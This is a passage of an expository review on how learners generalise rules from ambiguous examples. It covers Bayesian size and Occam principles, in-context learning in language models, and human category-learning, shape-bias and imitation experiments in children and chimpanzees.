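By the third example, the evidence outweighs the 100 to 1 prior. After the fourth, the learner has almost given up "even", although all four examples are even and still fit more than one rule.

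The size principle isn't enough on its own, though. "Powers of two except 32, plus 37" also has six members and contains all four examples, so it has the same likelihood as "powers of two", and only a lower prior can make it less probable. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only the four examples, so its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two" ((6/4)⁴). The narrowest rule that fits is always the bare list of examples, so a learner that relied on size alone would never generalize.

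Tenenbaum leaves such rules out of his model, which amounts to giving them a prior of zero. The model includes 5,083 hypotheses, each either a familiar mathematical property or an unbroken range of numbers. Much of the model's inductive bias comes from this choice of hypotheses, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

Averaging over rules can also make a learner behave much like one that judges by similarity and uses no rules. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit many ranges of similar size, such as 16 to 23 and 15 to 24. None of these ranges dominates the posterior, so the probability that a new number belongs falls gradually as the number gets further from the examples. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one rule (powers of two) dominates, and the answers become nearly all or nothing, as they did for Tenenbaum's human subjects.

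### When someone chooses the inputs first

The size principle depends on how the examples came about. Suppose a person picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 without regard to the rule, and the program then accepts each one. The likelihood now has two parts:

$$P(D \mid h) = P(\text{inputs}) \times P(\text{labels} \mid \text{inputs}, h).$$

The first part does not depend on the rule, and the second is 1 for every rule that fits. "Even" and "powers of two" therefore have equal likelihoods, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of "even" however many powers of two the person tries. Trying 10 would show which of the two rules is right, because 10 is even but not a power of two.

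Psychologists call it *strong sampling* when examples are drawn at random from the rule's members, and *weak sampling* when someone chooses the inputs first and then labels them. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow the size principle more often when strong sampling is explicit, but not consistently.

The film and restaurant prompt looks like weak sampling, because its writer presumably had some reviews and labelled them. Sentiment and topic then have equal likelihoods, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. If a learner treats the prompt this way, we can measure its prior directly by giving it examples where the two rules agree and testing it on reviews where they conflict.

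A learner that assumes strong sampling could reach a different answer. Suppose the four kinds of review are equally common, and the writer drew eight at random from those the rule labels 1 and eight from those it labels 0. If the rule is sentiment, each positive review had a one in two chance of being about a film, and each negative review had the same chance of being about a restaurant. The probability of drawing only the two kinds in the prompt is (1/2)¹⁶, and it is the same if the rule is topic. If the rule is "1 only if positive and a film", every review labeled 1 must be a positive film review, and each review labeled 0 has a one in three chance of being a negative restaurant review. The probability is then (1/3)⁸, about ten times as high. The rule "1 if positive or a film" gives the same probability. A learner that assumes random draws therefore has some reason to prefer rules that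 combine the two features, and would need a prior against such rules to choose sentiment or topic.

### Why flexible families of rules lose

Bayes' rule can also favour simple rules over complicated ones when both fit and their likelihoods are equal. For this to happen, the learner has to divide its prior among families of rules before dividing it among the rules within each family. The probability of the data under a family *M* is an average over the family's rules:

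$$P(D \mid M) = \sum_{h \in M} P(D \mid h)\,P(h \mid M).$$

For fixed inputs, these probabilities sum to 1 over all possible labellings. A flexible family can fit many labellings, so it assigns less probability to each.

Take the earlier example of reviews that differ in sentiment, topic and length. One family contains the six single-feature rules, and the other contains all 256 possible rules. Each family gives its members equal weight, and the inputs are a long and a short positive film review followed by a long and a short negative restaurant review:

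| Labels, in that order | Probability under the one-feature family | Probability under the unrestricted family |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/6 | 1/16 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2/6 | 1/16 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/6 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/6 | 1/16 |
| Each of the other 12 patterns | 0 | 1/16 |

The prompt shows the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0. Both families contain rules that fit it, but it is 5.3 times as probable under the one-feature family as under the other. If the learner gives the two families equal priors, its posterior for the one-feature family is 84%. Statisticians call this the Bayesian Occam effect. Twelve other patterns would have eliminated the one-feature family.

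The size principle works the same way. The rule "even" spreads its probability over 50⁴ sequences of four numbers, and "powers of two" over 6⁴. The ratio of these counts is the 4,823 in the earlier table.

However, the Occam effect depends on how the learner groups the rules. Giving the two families equal weight makes sentiment over 40 times as probable, before the learner sees any examples, as a rule found only in the unrestricted family. Giving all 256 rules equal weight would remove the preference for simplicity. The choice of basic features also matters, as it did for the shortest rule when "matching" replaced sentiment. With the ordinary features, sentiment and topic are both in the small family, so the effect favors neither. It matters more for choices between simple and complex rules, which experimenters have also tested in language models.

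### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something like Bayesian inference when they learn from a prompt. Their account starts with pretraining, the initial training in which a model learns to predict text. Documents tend to follow a consistent pattern. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept.

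Suppose a prompt says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The inference that helps with biographies also helps here, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability. In this account, the prior is how often each concept occurs in pretraining, and the prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by their posteriors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this amortized inference, meaning that the model learns the inference once, during training, and reuses it for every later prompt. The network only needs to give roughly the same outputs as Bayes' rule, and does not have to calculate it explicitly.

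Xie and colleagues proved a version of the proposal for artificial text. They assumed that each document comes from a concept that controls a hidden Markov model, a process that produces words while moving between unseen states, and that the language model has learned the distribution of documents perfectly. For a prompt of *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one, θ*, is

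$$\frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta^*)} \times e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},$$

where r_n(θ) is the average evidence per example for θ over θ*, as a log likelihood ratio. If it settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. One difficulty is that prompts are odd documents. A biography does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues showed that the right concept still wins in the limit of many examples if each example carries more evidence about the concept than the jumps can obscure.

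An ambiguous prompt may not meet that condition. If two concepts make the demonstrations equally probable, r_n(θ) is zero and the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio, however long the prompt is. Xie and colleagues also proved that the errors stay small when the model cannot distinguish some concepts, because such concepts give similar outputs. But their proof assumes that the test input comes from the same distribution as the examples, and a conflict item does not.

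If the proposal is right, a model given the film and restaurant prompt should favour whichever kind of labelling was more common in pretraining, and should divide its probability between the two answers in proportion to the posterior probabilities of the two rules. Adding one labelled example for which the rules clearly give different answers should shift those probabilities sharply. The texts of the reviews should also matter, because the likelihood covers the whole example and not just its label. If lists sorted by topic tend to mix films with restaurants, and lists sorted by sentiment tend to cover only one of them, then the mixture in the prompt is evidence for topic.

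An experiment in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) fits the expected effect of a conflict item. Its ambiguous prompts contained pairs such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, where the answer is both the first number and the even number. After these prompts, the model never gave the even number on new lists. After demonstrations such as [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, which rule out "first number", it gave the even number 94% of the time. A Bayesian learner with a higher prior for "first number" would behave this way, but so would almost any learner with a bias toward position. The score of zero also doesn't show how strong the prior is if the model gives only its most probable answer.

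Xie and colleagues tested their theory by training small networks on about ten million words of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with the length of each one, as the theory predicts. When the training text had only one concept, extra examples did not help. Networks also failed on prompts from concepts that were absent from training. Networks with 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss on held-out text, but their accuracies on prompts were 81% and 85%. Prompts are so unlike ordinary documents that a network's performance on documents does not determine its accuracy on prompts.

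### Is the prior the mix of tasks in pretraining?

Taken literally, the proposal is that a model's prior over tasks matches their frequencies in pretraining. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 example inputs, each paired with its weighted sum plus noise. The researchers controlled how many different tasks appeared in training, so they could calculate the predictions of a Bayesian whose prior was exactly that set of tasks. They compared the network's predictions with these and with those of ridge regression, a standard method that is optimal if the weights can take any values and follow a bell curve.

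With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched a Bayesian estimator whose prior covered only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to depart from that estimator. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training sequences per task moved the network toward the estimator. Above the threshold, they moved it toward ridge regression, which handles new tasks well, even though matching the estimator would have given a lower training loss.

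In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) removed whole regions of tasks from training. Their tasks were directions in a ten-dimensional space, and training covered only directions within some angle of a fixed one. A Bayesian whose prior is the training distribution gives every other direction zero probability whatever the evidence, so it can at best choose the nearest direction in the training region. Once the training angle reached about 120 degrees, or about 135 degrees with noisy examples, the transformers performed well in every direction, including those nearly opposite to the centre of the training region. Xie and colleagues' networks had failed on unseen concepts, but they had been trained on only five.

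These results count strongly against the literal claim about the prior, at least for regression. They do not rule out a Bayesian description with some other prior, and ridge regression is itself Bayesian for a bell-curve prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* takes that route. The two strategies in its average are a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution they came from. Training shifts the odds between them:

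$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C.$$

Here *N* is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor fits the training data, and *C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the better fit, and the network generalizes. Later the better fit can outweigh the penalty, and the network returns to using the tasks it has memorized. Training on more tasks raises the penalty and delays this change. The formula has three adjustable numbers, α, γ and one inside *C*, which the researchers fitted to part of their data for each type of problem. It then predicted the networks' outputs closely, explaining 97% of the variance in regression.

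Although a suitable prior can fit the Bayesian account to almost any behaviour, the formula is constrained because it uses three numbers to cover many training runs. It also predicts, in disagreement with Raventós and colleagues, a slow drift back toward memorizing even with very many tasks. Experiments can test this prediction, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports such a drift. But the formula assumes a preference for simplicity, whereas the Occam effect follows from averaging over a flexible family. The analysis also covers only sequences like those in training and problems where two predictors explain nearly everything, so it does not yet extend to conflict items.

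How quickly task frequency falls off in pretraining also matters. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare light-tailed distributions, where unusual tasks are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed ones, where they are just uncommon. Suppose a single number describes each task, typical tasks are near 0, and the prompt comes from a task at 5. Under a standard bell curve, the prior at 5 is about 270,000 times lower than at 0, and the evidence from the examples has to make up for that difference. Under a common heavy-tailed curve, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, it is only 87 times lower. Azizian and Hasan show that heavier tails help a model select the right task when prompts differ from its training data, but make it generalize less well when training data are scarce. Their tests used numerical problems such as predicting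 random processes. If the results also hold for language, a model's choice between two rules will depend on how rare the rarer one is, and on whether training included enough unusual tasks to keep that rule's prior from being negligible.

### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

A model may fail to update its prior correctly, whatever that prior is. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every Bayesian learner has when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose such a learner has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.6. If it invents 20 more flips from its own predictions, treats them as real and predicts again, its answer must still be 0.6 on average, because the invented flips add no information about the coin. They found violations in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions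 held steady over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. It seems safer to conclude that their test rules out only Bayesian inference that ignores the order of the examples, which is the kind most accounts of learning from demonstrations assume. Order usually carries information in text, so a good Bayesian model of documents might treat a list of coin flips as a sequence with a trend. When a prompt is ambiguous, two orderings of the same reviews may therefore lead the model to infer different rules.

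Newer models can do much better when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their beliefs as evidence came in and compared the answers with exact calculations. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Models with reasoning could compute the correct posteriors, and when they could also run code, they could approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. This shows that a model can work out a posterior when asked for one, but it is not evidence that the same model weighs sentiment against topic in that way when it continues a list of labelled reviews.

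A model can also infer a rule well without using it well to make predictions. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion weights on both inference and prediction. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from evidence over several turns, and sometimes matched the Bayesian posterior, but their predictions of what would happen next did not reliably improve. An experimenter therefore has to ask these models which rule applies and also test them on conflict items, whereas asking would be enough for a Bayesian learner, because its predictions follow from its posterior.

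## How people generalize categories from ambiguous examples

Finding out what priors people have requires experiments, because Bayes' rule does not supply a learner's prior. Psychologists have run these experiments since the 1950s, mostly with simple objects that vary in a few features, and researchers now give language models some of the same tasks.

### Which rules are easy to learn

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the best-known of these experiments in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961). They used eight objects that varied in three features, such as shape, color and size, with two values each. A rule put four objects in one category and four in the other. On each trial, a participant saw one object, guessed its category and then heard the right answer. Seventy rules divide eight objects evenly, and they reduce to six types if we ignore which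 feature plays which part.

Shepard and colleagues tested only six people. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated the experiment with 120 students. Each student learned two types, so 40 students learned each one. Students stopped after 32 trials in a row without an error, or after 400 trials. The last column of the table gives their average error rate over the full 400 trials, counting any trials left after a student stopped as error-free.

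| Type | Example of a category | Length of Feldman's formula | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1 | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 | 3.2% |
| III | Squares, but with the small black triangle in place of the small white square | 6 | 6.1% |
| IV | Anything with at least two of the properties square, black and large | 6 | 6.5% |
| V | Squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | 6 | 7.5% |
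| VI | Anything with one or all three of the properties square, black and large | 10 | 14.3% |

In both studies, Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V came next, with no reliable difference among them, and Type VI was the hardest.

People found Type II surprisingly easy. Each object in it differs by a single feature from one member of its own category and from two members of the other, so a learner that simply extends labels to similar objects should find it harder than Type IV. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore size, which is irrelevant in Type II but not in Types III to V. Consistent with this, Type II becomes harder than Types III, IV and V when the features are hard to attend to separately, like the hue, brightness and saturation of a color patch.

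Feldman offered a simpler explanation of the order in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). The *Boolean complexity* of a rule is the length of the shortest formula that states it using "and", "or" and "not". Length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. "Square" has length 1, and "black and square, or white and triangle" has length 4. Feldman's lengths for the six types, shown in the table, follow the same order as people's errors.

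Feldman then tested 215 people on 41 types of rule with three or four features. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants had 10 to 20 seconds to view a screen showing all the amoebas, separated into members and non-members of a species. They then classified each amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. It was also higher when the smaller group was labeled as the species, although swapping the labels does not change a rule's complexity. Complexity and this labeling effect together explained about half of the variance in accuracy.

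The match with the six types is less exact than it looked. Feldman shortened the formulas using hand-made methods, and Vigo (2006) pointed out in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* that some can be shortened further. The Type III category in the table is the same as "large and square, or small and black", which has length 4. Type IV can be stated as "square and (black or large), or black and large", which has length 5. This makes Type III no more complex than Type II, although the students made nearly twice as many errors on it.

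Like every measure of simplicity, this one also depends on the language used to state the rules, here the operations that count as basic. If we add the operation "one or the other but not both", the formula for Type VI shrinks to length 3, shorter than any formula for Type IV. People find Type VI much harder than Type IV, so the language of "and", "or" and "not" fits their difficulties better than the extended one. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important but noted that it concerns a restricted domain.

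These experiments measure how easily people learn a rule, not which rule they choose when several fit. Participants in Shepard's and Feldman's experiments saw the right label for every object, so by the end only one way of dividing the objects fit the labels. In *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003), Feldman suggests that people infer the simplest category consistent with the examples, but his main evidence there is again how well people learn categories of different complexity. A person might find Type VI hard to memorize without having a settled preference between two easier rules.

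### Nine labeled objects and seven new ones

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, left some objects unlabeled. Their cards showed geometric forms that varied in color, form, size and number, which makes 16 possible cards. If we write 1 or 0 for each feature, the participants learned these nine:

- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

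The 32 participants went through the nine cards up to 16 times, with feedback after each answer, and 19 of them completed a run without an error. They then classified all 16 cards without feedback. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label the seven new cards, all consistent with the training cards.

No single feature separates the two categories. Sorting by either the first or the third feature gives the right answer for seven of the nine cards, so a person who uses one of them has to remember two exceptions.

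Medin and Schaffer proposed that people store the individual cards and compare new ones with them. In their model, each feature on which two cards differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is the same for every feature, call it *s*, and if d(x, e) is the number of features on which cards *x* and *e* differ, then

$$P(\text{A} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{e \in \text{A}} s^{\,d(x,e)}}{\sum_{e \in \text{A or B}} s^{\,d(x,e)}}.$$

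The new card 1000 differs by one feature from one card in category A (1010) and from two cards in category B (1100 and 0000). With *s* = 0.2, its similarities to the cards in each category add up to 0.32 for A and 0.45 for B, so the probability of answering A is 42%. Someone who used only the first feature would always answer A.

In a prototype model, people instead compare each card with a *prototype*, the most typical member of a category. The prototype of category A is 1111, because 1 is the more common value there for every feature. The card 1110 is closer to this prototype than 1010 is, so the prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier to learn. The stored-card model predicts the opposite, because 1010 closely resembles two other A cards and no B card, while 1110 closely resembles one A card and two B cards. Participants found 1010 easier, making an average of 3.3 errors on it and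 4.9 on 1110.

Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with another 32 people and drawings of faces that differed in the height and separation of the eyes, the length of the nose and the height of the mouth. Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, used drawings of rocket ships with 227 students. The next table shows what each strategy predicts for the seven new objects, and how often people in each experiment put them in category A. The rocket ship figures cover the more accurate half of the students.

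| New object | By feature 1 | By feature 3 | By similarity | Shapes | Faces | Rocket ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | A | B | A | 59% | 72% | 59% |
| 1000 | A | B | B | 31% | 56% | 37% |
| 1111 | A | A | A | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| 0010 | B | A | B | 34% | 23% | 35% |
| 0101 | B | B | B | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| 0011 | B | A | A | 62% | 39% | 58% |
| 0100 | B | B | B | 16% | 9% | 8% |

With shapes, the majority answers match the similarity column, apart from one tie. With faces, they match the first feature, eye height. The labeled examples had the same logical structure in both experiments, so the structure cannot explain the change. But the change doesn't necessarily mean that people switched from relying on stored examples to using a rule. In the best-fitting version of Medin and Schaffer's model for the faces, a difference in eye height reduces similarity to zero, so only stored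 faces with the same eye height count. Someone who attends to one feature that closely can answer like someone using a one-feature rule. Nosofsky and Johansen likewise note that an exemplar model accounts very well for Shepard's results, which seem at first to show rule learning.

Many of the students who classified rocket ships were not going by similarity, although the averages also look as if they were. Palmeri and Nosofsky examined each student's seven answers together. Of the 128 possible patterns, only 31 occurred, and three were much more common than the rest. Those three exactly matched sorting by feature 1, by feature 3 and by similarity. Some students said afterward that they had used simple rules, and others that they had just memorized the ships.

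A group average can describe a strategy that few people in the group use. If half of a group goes by feature 1 and the other half by feature 3, the group will put 1001, 1000, 0010 and 0011 in category A half the time, as though everyone were guessing.

*Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley, 1994) accounts for such differences with a model called RULEX. The model tries simple rules one at a time, keeps one that works well enough and stores some of the exceptions. Chance affects which rule it tries first and which exceptions it stores, so simulated learners end up with different rules. Palmeri and Nosofsky compared RULEX with ALCOVE, a neural network version of the exemplar model. Both models explained about 99% of the variance in the average answers, but RULEX explained 68% of the variance in how often each individual pattern occurred, while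 ALCOVE explained 51%. RULEX overestimated how many students followed one feature and underestimated how many followed similarity, and ALCOVE did the reverse. Palmeri and Nosofsky suggest that some people use rules and others use stored examples.

A close fit to averages is weak evidence for any one model, because very different models achieve it. Rational Rules, a Bayesian model by Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), gives shorter logical rules a higher prior and stores no examples. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) report in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* that Rational Rules explains 98% of the variance in another set of human answers to the same 16 objects.

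Differences in how people generalize may be fairly stable. *Individual differences in learning and transfer* (2014) classified people as rule learners or exemplar learners by how they extended a pattern beyond the examples they had seen. In a separate category task, the rule learners were less likely to be influenced by an object's incidental resemblance to a training example.

### Sorting without any labels

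In the experiments so far, feedback pushed people toward some answers. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) gave no feedback in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*. They gave students drawings of ten cartoon animals, asked them to sort the drawings into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural or sensible, and told them there was no correct answer.

The animals varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Two were prototypes that differed from each other in all four features, and each of the other eight matched one of the prototypes in three features. A student could put each prototype with the four animals that resembled it. Philosophers and psychologists call such a group a *family resemblance* category, because its members are alike overall but no single feature is common to all of them. Many psychologists believed that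 everyday categories such as "bird" and "tool" work this way.

Every student sorted the animals by a single feature rather than by family resemblance, for instance putting the four-legged animals in one group and the eight-legged ones in the other. Medin and colleagues then tried to discourage this. They raised the number of features to six, drew every long tail differently so that the animals would look more like real individuals, told students to use all the properties, and replaced the drawings with descriptions of people's personalities. Sorting by family resemblance remained very rare.

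The instructions may have encouraged students a little to sort by a single feature, since each feature divided the ten animals five and five and a student looking for two equal groups could use any of them. But sorting by family resemblance also gave two equal groups, and nobody chose it in the first experiment. Ahn and Medin (1989), in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, suggest that people first look for a defining feature and form their initial groups around it.

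The preference for sorting by a single feature weakened when students had a reason to connect the features. They sorted by properties that occurred together instead, especially if one could plausibly cause the other. When Medin and colleagues supplied background knowledge that made such connections obvious, sorting by family resemblance became fairly common, even though students could still have used a single feature.

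### Names and the shape bias

In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) studied which single feature people use to generalize a category. They showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name such as "dax", and asked which other objects were also daxes. The other objects differed from it in shape, size or texture. Other participants heard no name and had to say which objects went together.

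In all four experiments, participants of every age gave shape more weight than size or texture. This preference is called the *shape bias*, and researchers now often test vision-language models for it. The bias grew somewhat between the ages of two and three, and much more between early childhood and adulthood. In young children, it was far stronger when the object had a name. Since the objects were the same whether or not they were named, Landau and colleagues argued that the bias comes from learning language and not from perception in general.

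Smith and colleagues tested this idea in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002) by trying to teach children the bias. Over seven weeks, 17-month-olds played with objects from four made-up categories, each with its own name and shape. Afterward, when the children heard a new object's name, they applied it to other objects of the same shape, which most children that age do not do reliably. They also learned object names outside the laboratory faster than untrained children. On this view, children notice that the names they already know mostly go with shapes, and they come to attend to shape whenever they hear a new name.

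Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, found that two- and three-year-olds chose by shape just as much when asked for an object "of the same kind" as when they heard a new name. They rejected the view that the bias is a learned association between names and shapes, and concluded that children use shape because they believe it indicates what kind of thing an object is.

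Neither finding settles the dispute. The training study shows that experience with names can produce a shape bias, but not that children normally acquire one this way. Two-year-olds already know many names, so a habit that began with naming could have spread to questions about kinds by the time Diesendruck and Bloom tested for it.

Both sides have to explain why the bias depends on what children think they are naming. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning*, found that two-year-olds extended the name of a solid object by its shape but the name of a soft substance, such as a pile of cream, by its material. In *Word Learning Is 'Smart'*, Booth and Waxman (2002) told some three-year-olds that a set of simple objects were tools and told others that the same objects were living things. Children who thought the objects were tools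 extended the name by shape, while those who thought they were alive used both shape and texture.

### One example against several

The number of examples can also change which category people infer, even when the extra examples rule nothing out. In Tenenbaum's number game, eight people saw one or more numbers that a program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After the single example 60, they gave middling ratings to many numbers, and somewhat higher ones to numbers that were close to 60 or shared some arithmetical property with it. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they gave high ratings to multiples of ten and low ratings to almost everything else. All four examples are also even and multiples of five, but few participants seem to have thought those rules likely.

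The size principle predicts this narrowing because Tenenbaum told participants that the examples were random draws. The experiment was small, and people know a lot about numbers, so it does not show how they would treat less familiar categories.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) extended the idea to words in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. Suppose someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Adults saw one or three examples of a new word, then picked out other things with the same name from an array of 24 animals, vehicles and vegetables. After one Dalmatian, they included other breeds of dog about three quarters of the time. After three Dalmatians, they did so less than a tenth of the time. Three- and four-year-olds also generalized more narrowly after three examples, though after one they included other breeds less often than adults did.

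Other researchers have had mixed results with this task. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) reported that the narrowing no longer appeared when adults saw the three examples one after another instead of side by side. They attributed Xu and Tenenbaum's result to the ease of comparing objects that are in view together. Lewis and Frank (2018) reproduced both results in *Still Suspicious*, using 12 experiments with 600 people. The two earlier studies had also differed in whether the trials with one example came before or after those with three, and Lewis and Frank found that this order mattered, while the timing of the examples did not. Someone who has just answered a question about one Dalmatian may take three Dalmatians as a hint that a different answer is wanted.

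In *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) found that, after three examples of one subcategory, children who knew more about subcategories, such as kinds of dog, generalized more broadly than children who knew less, and more broadly than adults. If the narrowing came from Bayesian inference over known categories, the more knowledgeable children should have narrowed more. Xu and Tenenbaum's model could not reproduce this result, even with children's own similarity judgments as input.

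### More than a preference for simplicity

A preference for short rules would explain why students sort animals by one feature, and much of the order of difficulty that Shepard found. It cannot explain why children choose shape over texture, because each rule needs only one feature. It also cannot explain why adults stop taking a new word to mean "dog" after seeing it applied to three Dalmatians, because "Dalmatian" is no simpler. People's biases in these experiments are strong, but a new set of drawings, a name or a sentence about what an object is for can change them.

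Such different biases could still have a common source. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) propose that people are adapted to the problems they meet in everyday life. They had a language model write about 10,000 realistic classification problems, such as using a food's sodium, fat and protein to judge whether it is healthy. In most of these problems, only a few features mattered. They then trained a neural network on the problems and compared its behavior with people's in experiments that included Shepard's six types and Medin and Schaffer's nine examples. Across 15 experiments on categories, numerical relationships and decisions, networks trained this way predicted people's choices better than several established psychological models.

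If this explanation is right, people may favor single features because one is often enough. The training problems resembled real datasets in several statistical respects, including how few features mattered. But a language model trained on human text wrote the problems, so they may already reflect human ideas about which features are worth using. The network's success would then come partly from copying the biases it was supposed to explain.

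## How people infer what a demonstrator intends

In most experiments on categories, participants have little reason to ask why they are seeing these particular objects. Outside the laboratory, examples often come from other people, and Shafto, Goodman and Frank point out in *Learning from others* that such data result from human actions. A person picks an example from the available options for a purpose. An observer who can guess the purpose and see the options can therefore learn from the choice as well as from the example.

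### Switching on a lamp with the head

In 1988, Andrew Meltzoff reported that 14-month-olds who had watched an adult switch on a light box with the forehead often did the same a week later, although using their hands would have been easier. The demonstration fits both the rule "press the box with your head" and the rule "press the box however you like".

Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, varied whether the adult could have used her hands to press the lamp. Thirteen infants saw an adult whose hands were free, and another 14 saw an adult who pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, nine of the 13 infants who had seen free hands (69%) pressed the lamp with their heads, compared with three of the 14 who had seen the blanket (21%). All the infants also pressed it with their hands.

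Gergely and colleagues infer that infants copy an unusual action only if it seems the most sensible one available. An adult who turns on a light with her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason, so using the head may offer some advantage. An adult holding a blanket can't use her hands, but the infants can use theirs, so they don't have her reason to use the head. In Bayesian terms, someone who has free hands and only wants light is unlikely to use her head, so doing so is evidence for the rule that mentions the head. When her hands are full, both rules lead to the same movement, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

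Other researchers have found the same difference but explained it without assuming that infants reason about the adult's choices. According to Markus Paulus and colleagues, infants copy movements that match their own. Infants usually lean on their hands to press the lamp with their heads, and the adult with free hands also had hers on the table. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, describe two of Paulus and colleagues' tests. In one, the adult rested each hand on a ball on the table, so her hands were occupied but still where infants would put their own, and infants copied her about as readily as when her hands were free. In the other, infants could reach the lamp without leaning on their hands, and the difference between the conditions disappeared. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence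 for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that these results have other explanations.

The blanket may also distract infants from the head movement. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, 71% of infants copied the adult whose hands were free and 29% copied the adult whose hands were occupied by the blanket, much as in the original study. But when the researchers familiarized infants with the blanket scene beforehand, 73% copied the adult whose hands were occupied. This is hard to explain if infants had failed to copy her because they saw that she couldn't use her hands. Adding a distraction to the free-hands demonstration lowered copying to 53%, but with about 15 infants per group, this drop could easily be due to chance.

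Heimann and colleagues did not find the original difference. They tested 63 infants in a laboratory or in familiar surroundings, and nearly half copied the head touch, whether or not a blanket covered the adult's hands. However, their adults did not act cold, so the infants may not have understood why the blanket was there. The original result seems to replicate when experimenters follow the original procedure closely. But the blanket changes the adult's posture and appearance as well as her options, so the result is weak evidence that infants reason about options.

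### Copying steps that do nothing

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) gave the same demonstration to 12 young chimpanzees and 16 three- and four-year-old children. An adult pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then into a hole in the front, and pulled out a reward. The first step was useless because a barrier under the top hole blocked the stick. The experiment used an opaque version of the box and a clear one that left the barrier visible.

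The table gives the median share of each individual's stick insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

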